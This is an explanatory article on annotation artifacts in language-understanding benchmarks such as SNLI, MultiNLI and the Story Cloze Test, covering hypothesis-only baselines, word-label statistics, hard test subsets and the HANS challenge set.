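# Annotation artifacts and shortcut learning in language-understanding benchmarks

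## How a test of language understanding can give away its answers

Annotation artifacts are accidental patterns in test questions that help predict the right answers. They come from the way people wrote the questions. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have found them in many benchmarks, the standard sets of questions with known answers that the field uses to measure how well a computer model understands text. A model can score well on such a benchmark partly by picking up these patterns.

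### Three kinds of question

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from a first, the premise. It became a standard test through SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs that Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Stanford presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). Crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments, saw a premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one for each of the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The hypothesis that there are at least three people on the dock is labeled entailment because it follows from the premise. "A woman is not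 taking money for any of her sticks" is labeled contradiction. The hypothesis that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family is labeled neutral because it may or may not be true.

A Winograd schema tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. Hector Levesque proposed the format as a challenge for AI, and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives its most famous example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The two sentences are otherwise identical, so a hint anywhere outside the changed word points to the wrong answer in one of them.

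In the remaining kind of test, a system picks the most likely ending. *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Story Cloze Test, in which a system reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two final sentences. In one story, Gina loses her phone at her grandparents' house, fails to find it in the living room, remembers that she was in the car earlier, and runs outside with her dad's keys. In one ending she finds the phone in the car, and in the other she doesn't want her phone anymore.

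### Why a fresh test set is not enough

Most of these benchmarks have a training set and a test set. A model learns from the training set, which includes the answers, and researchers then count how many test items it gets right. Since about 2018, models have usually learned to predict words across a very large body of general text (pre-training) before training further on examples of the specific task (fine-tuning).

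A test score should be compared with what a system could get without understanding the questions. Random guessing gets 50% of two-way questions right and 33% of three-way ones. The majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer, scores higher when some answers are more common than others. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) compared ten NLI datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, and the majority baseline scored 34% on SNLI and 85% on a two-label dataset about adjectives. An accuracy of 85% would therefore be far above the baseline on SNLI but no better than the baseline on the adjective dataset.

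Neither floor protects against patterns in the wording, and testing on unseen items doesn't either. The makers of a benchmark usually collect all its items in one process, shuffle them and split them into training and test sets. Suppose people writing contradictions often use the word "not", so that 80% of the hypotheses containing it are contradictions (the figure is invented). After the shuffle, the proportion will be close to 80% in both sets. A model that has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever "not" appears will do well on those test items even though it has never seen them, and its score won't distinguish it from a model that compares the two sentences. Collecting ten times as many items by the same process would not remove the pattern.

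Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a toy experiment in which they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once position no longer predicted shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures with the same layout could not determine which rule the network had learned.

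In the invented NLI case, the word "not" is a cue, a feature of an item that predicts the answer without the intended reasoning. The rule "not means contradiction" is a shortcut, a rule a model has learned that relies on a cue and works on the test but not on the task in general. A cue can reflect the world, as when grass in a photograph predicts a cow. An annotation artifact is a cue that comes from how the dataset was written. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts do not make any single item wrong. The sentence about the woman taking no money, for example, is a valid contradiction. The problem is how often such sentences carry that label, which checking items one by one does not reveal.

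### What a partial-input baseline can show

The standard way to look for cues is to test whether a model can do well without information it should need. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes how to build such a test, called a partial-input baseline, by training a new model from scratch on only part of each training item and scoring it on the same part of each test item. In NLI, the model is usually given only the hypothesis. The correct label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so a score well above the majority baseline means that the wording of the hypothesis gives away some of the answers.

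A low score is much less informative than a high one. To show this, Feng and colleagues built a deliberately absurd dataset. They copied each SNLI item three times, gave the copies the three different labels, and replaced each premise with the name of its label. Every hypothesis occurs equally often with every label, so a hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance, but a model given the whole item can read the answer from the premise. A baseline's low score rules out only the patterns it could find in the part of the item it saw, and patterns that need both parts may remain.

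To compare results across tests with different numbers of answers, it helps to express the partial score as a share of the full one, after subtracting from both what guessing would earn:

retained share = (score with part of the input − chance) ÷ (score with full input − chance)

Suppose each question on a test has four options, so that chance accuracy is 25%. A model trained on whole items scores 85%, and one trained on the answer options alone scores 55%. The retained share of above-chance accuracy is (55 − 25) ÷ (85 − 25), or 50%. Dividing 55 by 85 would give 65%, which is too high because both scores include the 25% expected from guessing.

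The ratio compares two scores, usually from separately trained models, so it does not measure what the full-input model relies on. The ratio could be 50% whether that model gets half of its gain over chance from the cues or gets all of it from reading the whole input.

### A cue in the data, a cue in use, and a model with nothing else

Discussions of artifacts often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that a cue exists in the data, that a model uses it, and that the model can do nothing else. A partial-input baseline supports only the first. Testing the second requires changing the cue while keeping the right answer fixed, or changing the right answer while keeping the cue fixed, and observing how the model responds. A model that uses a cue when it is available may still manage without it, so testing the third requires items where the cue is missing or misleading.

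Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, treat a strong partial-input baseline as a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, but not as proof that it does. They support this with a thought experiment in which a person learns a task from examples that contain giveaways. If the teacher hides the relevant context, the learner has to rely on the giveaways, but with the full examples in view, the same learner may well learn the task properly.

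A recent example of a very strong cue comes from outside the older language benchmarks. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined tests in which a language model, acting as judge, has to find the step where an AI agent's run went wrong. In one set of 311 runs from a text-game agent, the benchmark's makers had planted a single error in each run. As a side effect of their method, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of the runs. Picking the last step with any written reasoning, without reading it, therefore gives the right answer 99.7% of the time.

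GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that the researchers used without fine-tuning, scored only 58.8%. When they filled the empty later steps with plausible reasoning, which moved the cue to the end of the run, its accuracy dropped by 4.2 points and none of its correct answers at the old stopping point moved to the new one. It was not following the cue. Models fine-tuned on the benchmark's own labels behaved quite differently. They scored 99.7% or more on the original runs and lost between 31 and 99 points on the altered ones. The smaller of the two models had almost nothing left. The larger still got about two thirds right, so it depended heavily on the cue without being helpless when the cue moved. (Even that remainder is hard to credit to reasoning, since a simple word-based classifier that looked at one step at a time found the error in all 311 runs.)

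### The early warning from the Story Cloze Test

Mostafazadeh and colleagues knew that a test could give away its answers when they designed the Story Cloze Test. It was meant to replace an older exercise in which a system had to guess a missing event in a chain. Ranking guesses by how common they were (always trying "X said" early, for instance) had proved very hard to beat on that exercise. For the new test, crowd workers read the first four sentences of a story and wrote one right and one wrong ending. The same person wrote both, which kept differences between writers from giving the answer away. Each ending had to make sense when read alone, and other workers checked the finished stories. People got every item right, while the best of the original computer baselines scored 58.5%.

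Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, then trained a classifier on the endings alone, without the stories. They used logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features. The features were sentence length, sequences of four characters, and sequences of one to five words in which part-of-speech tags replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The classifier labeled 64.5% of single endings correctly. When it chose between two endings, as the test requires, it was right for 72.4% of pairs. Zheng Cai, Lifu Tu and Kevin Gimpel, working at the same time, got 72.5% with another system that did not use the story.

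Both scores were about 14 points above the best published result of the year before. Mostafazadeh, Roth and colleagues (2017) report in *LSDSem 2017 Shared Task* that eight teams entered that year's competition. Only two rival teams, at 74.4% and 72.8%, did better than the endings-only classifier, which scored 72.4%. Schwartz's own team won with 75.2% by adding to that classifier a language model's estimate of how much more likely the story made each ending.

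With chance at 50%, the style features alone achieve 89% of the winning system's gain over chance (22.4 ÷ 25.2). The language model without the style features scored 67.7%, which is 70% of that gain. The two shares add up to 159% because different kinds of evidence can lead to the same correct answer, so the 89% figure doesn't mean that the story accounts for only the remaining 11% of the system's success.

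The result came from many small differences between right and wrong endings, which is probably why careful designers missed them. Right endings were slightly longer, averaging 8.75 words against 8.47. They also had more pronouns, more uses of "and" and more past-tense verbs at the end. Wrong endings more often began with a name, finished on a common noun and used negative words such as "hates". In *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) later found that a classifier using length, sentiment and sentence complexity together reached just 50.3% accuracy, while one using only short word sequences reached 69.7%.

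Schwartz and colleagues hypothesise that the habits arise because inventing a wrong ending puts a writer in a different frame of mind from completing a story sensibly, and they note some likeness to the style of deceptive writing. The competition's organisers were even more cautious, and left open whether the classifier had found an artifact of this test set or something general about how stories end.

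Sharma and colleagues tested this by collecting new items. This time workers took complete five-sentence stories and changed the last sentence until the story stopped making sense, keeping it close to its original length and doing more than inserting "not". The accuracy of an endings-only classifier fell from 71.5% on the old test to 64.4% on the new one. The leading system of early 2018, which did use the story, fell from 77.6% to 60.8%, below the classifier that ignored it. A simple word-similarity method rose from 53.9% to 59.4%, so the new items were not harder for every method. The leading system therefore probably owed much of its advantage to the endings. But the endings-only classifier still scored well above chance on the rewritten test, which had cues of its own.

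Poliak and colleagues cite the Story Cloze result as an inspiration for removing the premises from NLI datasets. Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith, who worked on the endings-only classifier, also worked on the study by Gururangan and colleagues, in which a classifier without the premises labelled about two thirds of SNLI correctly.

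## Inference labels predicted without the premise, from 2015

Like the writers of the Story Cloze endings, the people who wrote SNLI had to invent false sentences as well as true ones, quickly and in large numbers.

### How workers wrote the hypotheses

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* describes how about 2,500 workers helped build the corpus through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The premises came mostly from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs. A worker saw a caption without its photograph and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction).

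Earlier datasets had trouble establishing whether two sentences referred to the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. In SNLI, every hypothesis describes the same photo as its premise, so readers can assume that both refer to the same things. But this also made contradictions very easy to write, because the writer could use any activity that rules out the one in the caption. In one item, the premise describes a man inspecting a uniform, and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping."

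Other workers then gave four more labels to each of about 57,000 of the pairs, including the whole test set. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs. The majority label matched the writer's own 91% of the time, so the individual items were mostly sound.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected hypotheses in the same way but used different premises. They gave their 387 workers much the same instructions as those for SNLI. Their dataset, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres that include fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone calls. Its "matched" test set uses the five genres found in the training data, and its "mismatched" test set uses the other five.

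Williams and colleagues noticed one cue, negation, in their own data. In their development set (items set aside for use while building models), 48% of the items with a negation were contradictions, against about a third of items overall. Negation appeared in 31% of items, compared with 5% in SNLI. Their models did slightly better on items with a negation, and they suggested that the models might be using negation to predict contradiction.

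The SNLI instructions showed workers sample responses to the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The true caption was "There are animals outdoors," the possible one was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick," and the false one was "The pets are sitting on a couch." The true caption replaces specific words with general ones and drops the number, the possible one adds a purpose, and the false one changes what the dogs are doing.

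Gururangan and colleagues found the same recipes throughout the dataset. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly tied to entailment in SNLI, and purpose clauses are typical of neutral hypotheses. They think the example probably primed the workers. This is plausible, but it rests on the resemblance between the example and the hypotheses, since they did not collect hypotheses with a different example. Some workers would surely have found the recipes unaided, because they make the task easy. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) argues more generally that crowd workers' biases start with the instructions that dataset creators give them.

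### Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis

Three groups published hypothesis-only results in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results.

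Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, used Naive Bayes, an even simpler method that estimates how likely each word is under each label and multiplies the estimates. It scored 63.3% on SNLI. Poliak and colleagues' neural network, which reads the words in order, scored 69.0%.

A much stronger model did only slightly better on SNLI. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained RoBERTa, a large pre-trained language model from 2019, on hypotheses alone, and it scored 71.8%. Most of the cues in SNLI hypotheses therefore seem to be words and short phrases that even a crude method can find. RoBERTa gained more on MultiNLI, reaching 62.0% on the matched set, about eight points above fastText. The cues there may be subtler, or may depend more on the genre.

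### Measuring how much a word gives away

To find the cues, Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI). This compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) ÷ (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Here p(word, label) is the proportion of hypotheses that contain the word and have the label, p(word) is the proportion that contain the word, and p(label) is the proportion that have the label. PMI is zero when the word and the label are unrelated, and positive when they occur together more often than they would if unrelated.

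Suppose a dataset has 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 for each label, and three words occur in them as follows (all the counts are invented):

| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | PMI with contradiction | PMI after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 20 | 20 | 160 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| dog | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| zebra | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.02 |

For "not", p(word, label) is 160 ÷ 3,000, or 0.053. If the word and the label were unrelated, it would be (200 ÷ 3,000) × (1,000 ÷ 3,000), or 0.022. The first figure is 2.4 times the second, and the natural logarithm of 2.4 is 0.88.

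"Zebra" gets a higher PMI than "not", although it occurs only three times and may have landed under contradiction by chance. To deal with such words, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before calculating. The counts for "zebra" become 100, 100 and 103, which is almost even. Those for "not" become 120, 120 and 260, which still lean strongly toward contradiction. (The last column of the table treats the three labels as equally common after smoothing.)

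Poliak and colleagues used a more direct statistic, the probability of a label given a word:

p(label given word) = number of hypotheses with the word and the label ÷ number of hypotheses with the word

For "not" in the invented table, this probability is 160 ÷ 200, or 80%. Dividing it by the label's overall share and taking the logarithm gives the unsmoothed PMI. The probability has the same problem with rare words, so they left out words that occurred fewer than five times and sorted the rest by frequency.

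### The cues

In SNLI, entailed hypotheses tend to use general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", where the premise had a dog, a guitar or a beach. They also replace exact numbers with vague terms such as "some" or "at least". Neutral hypotheses add details that the premise leaves open, with adjectives ("tall", "sad"), superlatives ("first", "favorite") and reasons introduced by "because". Contradictions use negative words such as "nobody", "no" and "never". Many contain "sleeping", which is incompatible with nearly any activity, and many mention cats, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

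The length of a hypothesis is also a cue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Some workers apparently wrote true captions just by deleting words from the premise. Every word also occurs in the premise in 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses, compared with 0.2% of the others.

Some of these associations are very strong. Poliak and colleagues found that all 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 containing "sleeping". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that the phrase "nobody is" always appears with the contradiction label in SNLI.

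Each of the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of contradiction in SNLI occurs in at most 3.2% of contradictions. A classifier reaches 67% accuracy by combining many small hints, so banning a short list of words would not have fixed SNLI.

Phrases predict labels somewhat better than single words. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, looked for combinations of up to three words, allowing gaps between them, that predicted a label. A classifier using only predictive single words scored 60.2% on SNLI, and one using the combinations scored 64.4%. "Video games", for example, appears with the contradiction label 85.2% of the time. "Tall human" occurs in at least 500 training items and appears with the neutral label 99.7% of the time. Many people are unlikely to have come up with such an odd phrase separately, so it looks more like the habit of a few prolific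 workers who reused a template, which the SNLI instructions warned against.

### Ten datasets, made in three ways

Poliak and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only network on ten NLI datasets to see whether the problem went beyond SNLI and MultiNLI. They grouped the datasets by how they were made. In "elicited" datasets, people wrote a hypothesis to fit a given label. In "judged" datasets, the sentence pairs already existed or were generated automatically, and people only labeled them. "Recast" datasets were automatic conversions of data made for other language tasks.

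| Dataset | Type | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, matched (development set) | elicited | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR (properties of the people and things in an event) | recast | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail (school science questions) | judged | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI (common-sense likelihood) | judged | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ (paraphrases) | recast | 61.1% | 57.5% |
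| ADD-1 (adjectives added or removed) | judged | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK (sentences altered by rules) | judged | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR (pronouns) | recast | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MPE (four captions as the premise) | judged | 42.4% | 42.4% |

On six of the ten datasets, the network did better than always guessing the most common label, but for quite different reasons. SPR has hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient", and the network correctly predicted that experts are sentient and that a campaign is not. These predictions depend on knowledge about the world rather than a habit of the writers, but they still make the premise unnecessary. The network scored 86.6% on SPR, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that used the premise.

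In FN+, bad grammar gave away the label. The false hypotheses came from replacing a word in the premise with an unsuitable one, which produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations." Poliak and colleagues checked 200 of the network's answers by hand. They found that 88% of 50 hypotheses correctly labeled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 correctly labeled as not entailed.

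The two elicited datasets had by far the largest gains over the baseline, which fits the idea that writing hypotheses to fit a given label creates cues. Poliak and colleagues nevertheless saw no clear trend by type of construction, and dataset size complicates the comparison. The four datasets with no gain are also the four smallest, with at most about 10,000 items each, while the other six have 25,000 or more. The network may have had too few examples to learn the cues in the smaller datasets.

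Tsuchiya also found no gain on SICK, where the Naive Bayes classifier answered "neutral" for 4,919 of the 4,927 test items and scored 56.7%, the same as always giving that answer. Tsuchiya suggested that SICK lacked the cues of SNLI because its makers had produced its sentences by rule, although both datasets drew on the same photo captions. But SICK has just 4,500 training pairs, against about 549,000 in SNLI, so the classifier may have had too little data to learn any cues that were there.

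SICK contains patterns that a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect because they depend on both sentences. One baseline in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* used only the difference in length between the two sentences and how much wording they shared. It scored 69.6% on SICK, about 13 points higher than always predicting the most common label. Feng and colleagues later demonstrated this limitation of hypothesis-only classifiers with their artificial dataset.

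Dataset makers still test models on hypotheses alone. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two language models had F1 scores between 21% and 29% on this test and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. But F1 scores drop when a model neglects some of the labels. If the F1 score is a plain average over three equally common labels, a model that always answers "neutral" scores about 17%, though its accuracy is 33%. The low scores could therefore simply reflect models falling back on one or two answers when they had no premise. A classifier trained on the dataset's hypotheses would be a stricter test.

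### Easy and Hard items

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into Hard ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, and Easy ones, which it got right. They tested three leading NLI systems that read both sentences. The best, a neural network called DIIN that compares the premise and hypothesis word by word, scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, 93.4% on Easy items and 72.7% on Hard ones. On the matched MultiNLI set it scored 77.0% overall, 87.6% on Easy items and 64.1% on Hard ones. The other two systems scored lower than DIIN and also did worse on Hard items than on Easy ones.

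"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" concluded that most of the systems' success came from Easy items and that the systems relied heavily on artifacts. The first claim is true, but largely because about 67% of the SNLI test items are Easy. A system equally accurate on Easy and Hard items would get about 67% of its correct answers from the Easy ones. For DIIN, the figure works out to about 72%.

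The wording of every Hard item points to a wrong label, at least for fastText, the hypothesis-only classifier, so DIIN's 72.7% should not be read as its ability once the cues are gone. The Hard items would be a fair sample of the items without cues if fastText picked a label at random whenever it found no decisive cue, but it always chooses the label the wording favors, however slightly.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, the premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat, and the hypothesis is about a gentleman "with no chest hair" who wrangles his way through one. The correct label is entailment, but SNLI hypotheses containing "no" are usually labeled contradiction, and those containing "his way" are usually labeled neutral.

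A system that gives some weight to wording and some to the premise will thus be pushed toward the wrong answer on Hard items and the right one on Easy items. Its accuracy on items whose wording favors no label probably lies between the two scores. Hard items may also be more difficult for other reasons. Mislabeled items, for instance, are more likely to be classed as Hard, because their wording won't fit the label they were given. The Hard score does rule out that DIIN was just doing what fastText did, since a copy of that hypothesis-only classifier would get 0% on the Hard items. Random guessing would get about 33%.

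Scores fall further when the cues are more misleading. Liu and colleagues built their own hard set from items in which all the strongly predictive phrases pointed to a wrong label. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on it, compared with 82.7% on the original Hard set and 91.7% on the full SNLI test.

Better systems have narrowed the gap between accuracy on the original Hard set and on SNLI as a whole. DIIN scored 13.8 points lower on Hard than overall. A larger RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues trained on several datasets scored 84.5% on Hard and 92.7% overall, a gap of 8.2 points. The Hard items were the same for both models, so the improvement cannot have come from following the same cues more closely.

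Tsuchiya split SNLI in the same way, using the Naive Bayes classifier. The better of two neural networks scored 90.1% on the easy part and 65.6% on the hard part. As a more direct test, Tsuchiya then replaced every word of the premises with a symbol for "unknown word". The same trained network still scored 56.7% on the easy part, but only 34.7% on the hard part. With the premises replaced, the other network scored 66.0% on the easy part and 33.7% on the hard part.

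Tsuchiya concluded that the networks were not doing inference on easy items. The test shows that they had learned links between wording and labels. But their training included no blank premises, so their behavior without a premise is a poor guide to how they label items that have one. Other researchers ran most of the experiments that changed cues or premises in a more controlled way.

### What share of the score the hypothesis can recover

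The formula for the retained share roughly measures the problem. Comparing fastText on hypotheses with DIIN on whole items, the share is (67.0 − 33.3) ÷ (86.5 − 33.3), or 63%, for SNLI and (53.9 − 33.3) ÷ (77.0 − 33.3), or 47%, for the matched MultiNLI set. If the floor is the accuracy from always guessing the most common label instead of 33.3%, the SNLI figure stays at 63% and the MultiNLI figure falls to 44%.

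These calculations compare fastText, a simple word counter, with DIIN, one of the best NLI models of its day. A stronger hypothesis-only model might have predicted more labels correctly. Nie and colleagues' comparison is fairer because they trained RoBERTa on SNLI and MultiNLI together, both with and without the premises.

| Test set | Hypothesis only | Both sentences | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
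| SNLI | fastText, 67.0% | DIIN, 86.5% | 63% |
| SNLI | RoBERTa, 71.8% | RoBERTa, 92.6% | 65% |
| MultiNLI, matched | fastText, 53.9% | DIIN, 77.0% | 47% |
| MultiNLI, matched | RoBERTa, 62.0% | RoBERTa, 90.8% | 50% |

The shares hardly change, even though RoBERTa did much better than the earlier systems on both versions of the task. On SNLI, a model that never sees the premise can reach about two thirds of the above-chance accuracy of a model that sees both sentences, and on MultiNLI about half. The shares still do not show what the model with both sentences relies on.

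A high share can also come from a weak full-input score. In the *Adversarial NLI* dataset, workers wrote hypotheses to fool a model. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all their data, it scored 44.4% with both sentences and 42.8% with the hypothesis alone on the third and hardest round. The retained share is 86%, higher than for SNLI, because the score with both sentences was only about 11 points above chance. The hypotheses reveal much less about the labels than SNLI's do.

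### Why deleting the easy items may not help

Gururangan and colleagues warn that an obvious remedy, removing the items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right, can create new cues. For example, the word "no" is a strong sign of contradiction. If a dataset maker deletes all the contradictions that contain it, the word remains mainly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, and a model can learn that "no" means the answer is not contradiction.

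The invented table shows the same thing for "not". Deleting its 160 contradictions leaves 20 entailed and 20 neutral hypotheses, so no remaining hypothesis with the word is a contradiction. Deleting only 140 would leave 20 hypotheses under each label, and the word would no longer help predict the label. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing the cues across labels instead of trying to eliminate them. Balancing one word is simple, but SNLI has many cues, and deleting an item changes the counts for every other word in that item.

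They also point out that easy items can teach valid inferences. For example, a model trained without any items that pair "dog" with "animal" loses a useful example of entailment.

Liu and colleagues made a neural network called InferSent less dependent on the cues by removing some of its training data, but its overall accuracy fell. They removed SNLI items containing phrases that predicted a label more than 70% of the time, which left 43.8% of the training set. The retrained network scored 61.5% on their hard set, compared with 56.0% after training on a random sample of the same size and 58.9% after training on all the data. On the full test set it scored 80.9%, compared with 82.8% for the random sample and 84.5% for all the data. Lowering the threshold to 50% left only 4% of the training set, and accuracy on the full test set fell to 66.9%.

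### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models can write such sentences far more cheaply than crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested whether using them removes the artifacts. They had three language models from 2023 write new hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training premises, with nearly the same instructions the SNLI workers received, including the example with the dogs. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on each set, using the pre-trained model BERT.

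| Writer of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy (BERT) |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

The GPT-4 hypotheses were the easiest to classify, but they usually fit their intended labels. In a sample of 300 pairs, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with the intended label for 94.3% of GPT-4's items and 92.7% of SNLI's. The generated hypotheses also shared little wording with the human versions, so the models were not simply copying SNLI from memory.

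The models were more repetitive than people. "Swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times. The longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), reports that ten words were enough to classify more than 60% of each model's hypotheses correctly. Ten words from the human hypotheses did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

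The models also seem to have reproduced some of the workers' patterns. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% on other human ones. GPT-4 used general words for entailment ("person", "outdoors"), and its contradictions often described people sleeping. Several words that revealed the label came from the example in the instructions, such as "There" for entailment in GPT-4's sentences, "catch" for neutral in Llama's and "couch" for contradiction in Mistral's. In the human data too, 81% of the 477 hypotheses containing "couch" were contradictions.

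The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. SNLI's roughly 2,500 writers could read a page of advice that told them not to reuse a sentence for different captions. Each language model worked from a single prompt without that advice and handled each premise separately, so it had no record of its earlier sentences, thousands of which put people in a swimming pool.

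## Whether models rely on the cues: tests from 2018

A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can label about two thirds of SNLI correctly, but a model trained on both the premise and the hypothesis may not rely on the same cues. To test whether it does, researchers have written new items on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. They have also edited existing items to change the correct answer while keeping most of the wording.

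### Sentences that defeat three simple rules

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three heuristics that a model might learn instead of inference. All three depend on comparing the wording of the premise and hypothesis, so a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect them.

| Heuristic | What it assumes | A case where it fails |
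|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

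Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it in the table.

Some evidence for the first heuristic already existed. In 2018, as McCoy and colleagues recount, Aakanksha Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" to MultiNLI hypotheses. The addition reduces the overlap with the premise without changing the label, and the results suggested that models treat shared wording as a sign of entailment.

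That assumption is usually correct on MultiNLI. The training set has 2,419 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, and the heuristic gives the right label for 2,158 of them. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when the premise "I don't care" is paired with the hypothesis "I care". A model could handle these by keeping the first shortcut and learning a second one about negation.

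HANS has 30,000 pairs, generated from 30 sentence templates. Half of the templates fit one of the heuristics and half contradict one. McCoy and colleagues chose vocabulary that made every sentence plausible, such as doctors visiting lawyers or lawyers visiting doctors, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just for describing something odd. They trained four models on MultiNLI and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" predictions as "not entailed", so chance accuracy on HANS is 50%.

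| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, heuristic right (overlap / subsequence / constituent) | HANS, heuristic wrong (overlap / subsequence / constituent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 99 / 100 / 97% | 1 / 2 / 3% |
| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77% | 98 / 100 / 99% | 1 / 2 / 1% |
| SPINN (uses a parse tree) | 67% | 96 / 96 / 93% | 2 / 6 / 11% |
| BERT (pre-trained) | 84% | 95 / 99 / 98% | 16 / 4 / 16% |

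The models answered "entailment" to nearly everything. BERT was almost always right on the half of HANS where that is the correct answer and almost always wrong on the other half, so its average over the six parts was 55%, close to chance. It got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, averaging 76%, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in another study. They scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on non-entailed pairs, so their mistakes, unlike the models', did not come from the heuristics. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS.

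HANS gives good evidence that these models had learned something close to the overlap rule, but much less evidence about what produced their MultiNLI scores. The 2,419 pairs to which the strict rule applies are 0.6% of the MultiNLI training set, so the rule can't account for much of BERT's 84%. A looser version, in which a lot of shared wording counts in favor of entailment, could affect many more items, but HANS does not measure that effect.

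The failure is also weak evidence of a limit on what BERT can learn. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the same templates to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MultiNLI score hardly changed (84.4% against 84.1%).

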